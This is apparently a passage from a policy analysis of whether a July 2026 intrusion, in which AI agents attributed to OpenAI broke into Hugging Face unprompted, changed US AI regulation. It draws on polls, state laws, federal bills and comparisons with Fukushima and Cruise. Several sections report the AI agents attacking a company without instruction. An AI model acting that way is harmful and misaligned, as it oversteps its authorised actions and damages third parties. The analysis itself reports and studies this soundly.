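On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a law that her coalition had passed the previous autumn to keep reactors running for an average of 12 more years. The next day the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut for three months. On 27 March the state of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's Christian Democrats had governed since 1953, held an election. The Greens doubled their vote to 24% and took over the state government. The federal government announced a permanent phase-out of nuclear power on 30 May, and the Bundestag passed it on 30 June with support from nearly every party.

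A shift in opinion can hardly have caused the first step, because most Germans had already wanted a complete phase-out the summer before, and the government had defied them for months. It could do so while few people were thinking about reactors, but after the accident the public was paying attention and an important election was 13 days away.

There is some direct evidence that the coming state elections influenced Germany's moratorium. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published minutes of a meeting on 14 March at which the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, reportedly told industry leaders that the two were connected. The industry federation said the minutes misreported him. Merkel's government did not need to invent a policy, because it in effect returned to the phase-out that an earlier coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed in 2002.

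Britain's energy secretary, Chris Huhne, asked the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, to report on the lessons of the accident. Weightman's interim report in May found no reason to curtail operations at British plants, and that summer the government confirmed eight sites for new ones. British support for nuclear power probably dipped that spring but recovered within months, so if ministers had changed policy as quickly as Merkel did, they would have been responding to a short-lived change in opinion.

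Britons were split almost evenly on nuclear power in 2010, while most Germans opposed it. Germans who were angry about reactors could also vote Green, and in Baden-Württemberg many did. In Britain, the Conservatives and Labour both wanted new plants, so angry voters had less leverage over either party.

### Cruise and Gatwick

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after one of the company's taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, including by not showing officials the dragging at first, which Cruise disputed. The department already had the power to suspend the permits, so it did not need a new law or a vote.

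Public opinion probably did not stop Cruise in October. No national poll from those three weeks could have shown officials a shift, and AAA's poll in January found none. San Francisco's voters already opposed driverless taxis before the accident, and that had not kept state regulators from letting the companies expand in August, over the city's objections.

Britain's drone rules show that governments can act faster after an incident when they already have a proposal ready. The government banned drones within one kilometre of airports in July 2018 and consulted on further powers that summer. After reports of drones at Gatwick in December, ministers announced on 7 January 2019 that they would extend the ban to about five kilometres, and the wider zone took effect on 13 March. Police powers to stop and search suspected offenders needed an act of Parliament, which took until 2021.

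No matching polls exist from before and after the Gatwick drone sightings, so the effect of public opinion on the decision to widen the drone exclusion zone around airports can't be measured. The stranded passengers and the cost to airlines would have been reason enough to widen it.

| Accident | First big official step | Days after | Lasting change | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Commission appointed | 14 | Industry inspection body | about 8 months |
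| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 (Germany) | Reactor moratorium | 3 | Phase-out law passed | 111 |
| Fukushima (Britain) | Safety review | within days | None to the building plans | |
| Cruise, 2 October 2023 | Permits suspended | 22 | Cruise never resumed its driverless service | |
| Gatwick, 19 December 2018 | Wider no-fly zone announced | 19 | Zone in force | 84 |

Governments took all their first steps within about three weeks, too soon for even a good tracking poll to have more than one reading, so officials acted on the event and their guesses about how the public would react. A later shift in opinion could still affect whether the first step became permanent. But Germany was the only case where a lasting law followed within months, and the public majority there predated the accident.

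### Support for AI rules before July 2026

In the spring of 2026, polls with very different sponsors found that most Americans wanted the government to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) also reports that 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, including 77% of Republicans.

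The support held up when pollsters asked about specific rules. In a Verasight poll of 1,690 adults on 18–19 June, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety tests, 89% wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Respondents had to choose between support and opposition, which inflates such figures because people with no real view tend to agree with proposals that sound sensible.

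AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used a tougher test. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, made 1,007 likely voters choose between two policies, mostly with the best objection to each attached, and allowed "not sure":

| Choice offered, 10–11 June 2026 | First option (%) | Second option (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
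| Mandatory standards, or a temporary ban on stronger AI | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| A temporary ban on stronger AI, or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 20 |
| Required review before release, or voluntary review | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62 | 24 | 14 |

A ban drew 63% support when the only alternative was no rules at all, but 21% when standards were also an option. Both figures come from the same two-day survey, so supporters and opponents of a ban could each quote the one that suits them. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, an idea that had come up repeatedly in Congress. The institute recruited its sample from panels that people sign up for, which is a weakness, but a good deal of error would not erase the 70-point margin between standards and no regulation.

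Later polls had similar results. Labow reports that in late September eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to protect American workers and keep AI under human control. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. At the end of October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people).

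That last figure may not show a fall in support from June, when 82% told the AI Policy Institute that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show control over it. The June statement had a condition that made it easier to accept, and the October question apparently had none.

Eight in ten already favoured rules before the intrusion, so it could not have created a majority for them. AI regulation lacked voters who would reward or punish a politician over it.

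### How much voters cared

Before the intrusion, only 6% of registered voters named AI as one of their top two issues, according to The Argument's late-spring poll of 3,008 voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that 25% of respondents thought so but left AI out of their top two.

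Roughly 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue. About 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anything from about 4% to 11%. Believing that AI may kill everyone apparently made people hardly more likely to treat it as a political priority. The poll's presenters suspected that only a crisis would change that.

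Each month, the research firm Echelon Insights asks voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. In June, 4% chose AI as one of the two (Echelon Insights, 2026), and 4% did so again in July (Puck, 2026). The cost of living got 46% and 45%. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on a change from 4% would be about two points, so a doubling of AI's share would have shown up. But the July survey came too soon after OpenAI's announcement to show any slow effect.

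Congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much either. In a spring survey by Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of senior staff listed inflation among the three issues they thought would be most important to midterm voters, and 6% listed AI and data centres.

The elections on 3 November, more than three months after OpenAI's announcement, showed that the staff had been right. In October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Gallup, 2026). On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (*The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, PBS News, 2026).

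Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, asked voters after the election what had driven their vote. AI came last, at 1% (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This doesn't show that salience had fallen from 4% or 6%, because people name an issue as the country's second-biggest much more readily than they say it decided their vote. But it makes a large rise since June very unlikely.

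In the same survey, Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on. Voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, but they did not base their votes on AI.

### Where voters could decide directly

Data centres were the exception. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of midterm voters opposed building them in their community. Of 41 local ballot measures on the subject, Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The opposing side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement.

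In an election between candidates, someone who ranks AI last among sixteen issues votes on other things, such as prices. In a ballot measure, the same person votes on AI directly, and that vote counts as much as one from someone who thinks about nothing else. Italy held this kind of vote on nuclear power. Its referendum on new reactors was already scheduled when the Fukushima accident happened, and in June 2011 about 94% of voters rejected them.

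The 40 wins somewhat exaggerate national feeling, because measures of this kind mostly reach the ballot where opposition is already organised. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted there.

Opposition to local data centres had already jumped before OpenAI's announcement, so an AI accident did not cause this shift. Voters mentioned electricity bills, water and, in Buchanan's focus groups, "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought people were angry at a world changing too fast for them, not at any single thing AI had done. He pointed out that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, though he had not seen their private polling.

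### What was already under way

The state laws that bind AI developers in 2026 and 2027 were not a response to the intrusion. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

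Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, the month of the intrusion. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Illinois legislators normally finish their session at the end of May, so they had almost certainly passed the bill before anyone had heard of the intrusion.

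In Congress, too, much of what looks like a response began earlier. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* was discussing a federal proposal by June 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the most advanced models, already had its number, H.R. 9925, on 27 July. That was six days after OpenAI's announcement, too soon for anyone to have written a comprehensive law from scratch.

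### What came afterwards

This table lists the main official steps in order. None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Date | Step | Link to the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | None possible |
| September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their evaluation bill | None possible |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | None possible |
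| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Almost certainly none |
| **21 July 2026** | **OpenAI takes responsibility for the intrusion** | |
| By 27 July | FRONTIER Act before the House | Drafting must have begun earlier |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Same month as insiders' warnings |
| September | Hawley and Blumenthal demand a vote on their bill | Their letter cites AI agents hacking public sites |
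| October | Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI | They reportedly cover safety incidents |
| Early December | MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act draft and revised FRONTIER Act | One provision fits it closely |

The clearest link is the Hawley–Blumenthal letter, which the two senators sent to congressional leaders in mid-September. In the letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" breaking into public websites had removed any lingering doubt about what such agents could do to the country's computer systems. The passage does not name Hugging Face, but the senators very likely had it mainly in mind. In Kingdon's terms, they already had the proposal, and the incidents gave them a problem to attach it to.

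On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute also made this connection in a letter to the leaders of the Senate. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and the accounts of whistleblowers together required binding federal standards. Like the senators, the coalition referred to incidents in the plural.

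The evidence is thinner for the other steps. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw systems far more advanced than those that broke into Hugging Face, and it also covers some precursors. The Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry into the AI companies in the summer and confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The request about safety incidents would cover the intrusion, but the agency's powers concern unfair and deceptive practices, and it had many other complaints about chatbots to look into.

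The three proposals on the table in December would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe how they differ:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
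| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before release | Two Democrats and one Republican |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which describes the July intrusion almost exactly. The draft goes far beyond preventing break-ins, since it would let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues do not name the intrusion as the reason for any of the three bills, and the liability clause could also have come from years of academic writing on AI liability.

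None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, but public opinion had not shifted, since in June only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from acting.

### The intrusion or the warnings?

The Hawley–Blumenthal letter came eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement. In the week before the letter, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their own products could threaten humanity. Solender credits those "doomsday warnings" with reviving older bills, including a bipartisan one that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties could introduce a safety bill within days.

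Congress is normally away for most of August and returns after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September. Even if the intrusion had persuaded senators in July, most of the visible activity would have had to wait until the week the warnings appeared. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the warnings, rather than the intrusion, were the trigger.

The letters from the senators and the coalition suggest that the employees' warnings and the intrusion reinforced each other. The employees were predicting disasters, and the intrusion was a real case of AI models attacking a company without being told to. In Engagious's focus groups, the account of the break-in also seemed to reach conservatives whom company leaders' predictions had not persuaded. A Republican senator who wanted to persuade Republican colleagues had good reason to write about hacking rather than extinction.

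### A short window

The intrusion and the warnings may have improved the chances of Congress passing an AI law, but by autumn those chances seemed to be fading, with no law passed. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor, according to the headline of Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Three senators also had bills, including a kill-switch bill that John Kennedy was about to introduce, but senators expected none to advance (Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The House then left for a six-week recess that ran past the election.

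The people in charge were unwilling to act. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and normally the president's signature. Eight in ten Americans supported action, but hardly any of them would change their vote over AI, so their support put little pressure on either man.

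This was easier because American voters had no party to turn to on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in its July report on the midterms that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters in Baden-Württemberg, by contrast, had a Green party that had opposed reactors for thirty years.

If officials' attention halves every two months, as German worry roughly did, less than a third of September's attention and about 15% of July's would be left when the new Congress meets in January 2027. That rate comes from a different country and a different subject, so the figures are only a guide to what a short window would look like. The drafts would also take time to have an effect, as most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law.

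### A steady rise

On the other reading, each incident adds to pressure that was already rising, so it need not produce a law by itself. Kingdon thought that a focusing event seldom puts a subject on the agenda alone, and that it works best by confirming something people already suspected. The sequence of laws and bills fits this reading, because requirements had been getting stricter for a year before the intrusion and have kept getting stricter since. California required safety frameworks and incident reports in 2025, Illinois added yearly outside audits in 2026, and the proposals of December 2026 include licences and government testers.

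By December the administration was in effect already requiring approval before companies released advanced models, according to Hashim and colleagues, who describe the MONITOR Act as formalizing that approach. A White House body called the SI Force had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Three months earlier the president was dismissing the danger. The intrusion may have contributed to this change, but so may the warnings, the election and whatever officials learned about newer models in the meantime.

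Whether attention builds up or drains away between incidents depends on how often they come. Suppose each one adds the same amount s to officials' attention, that the amount fades with a half-life of h months, and that incidents arrive every T months. After many incidents, the level just before the next one settles at

level = s ÷ (1 − 2^(−T/h)) − s

With a half-life of two months and one incident a year, attention just before each new incident is under 2% of s, so each accident opens a separate policy window that closes before the next. With an incident every six months, it is 14% of s. With one a month, it is about 2.4 times s and never returns to its starting level. The same short-lived reaction therefore produces separate windows when accidents are rare, as in nuclear power, and steady pressure when they are frequent. This calculation leaves out habituation, which would make later incidents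 add less and so lower these levels.

The evidence on voters weakens the second reading. If incidents were steadily adding to public pressure, AI's salience should have risen, and the 1% figure from November doesn't suggest that it did. The pressure seems to come from a much smaller group of senators, AI company employees, campaigners and state legislators. They face organised opposition from Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. It started with about $100 million and supported candidates in both parties at the midterms.

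Congress will have a chance to legislate in January for reasons unrelated to any accident. Democrats will take control, and Representative Ted Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan committee on AI to the party's leaders. Three detailed bills will be ready, which was not true when Congress returned in September. The bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and either the signature of a president who called the danger a hoax or a two-thirds vote in both houses.
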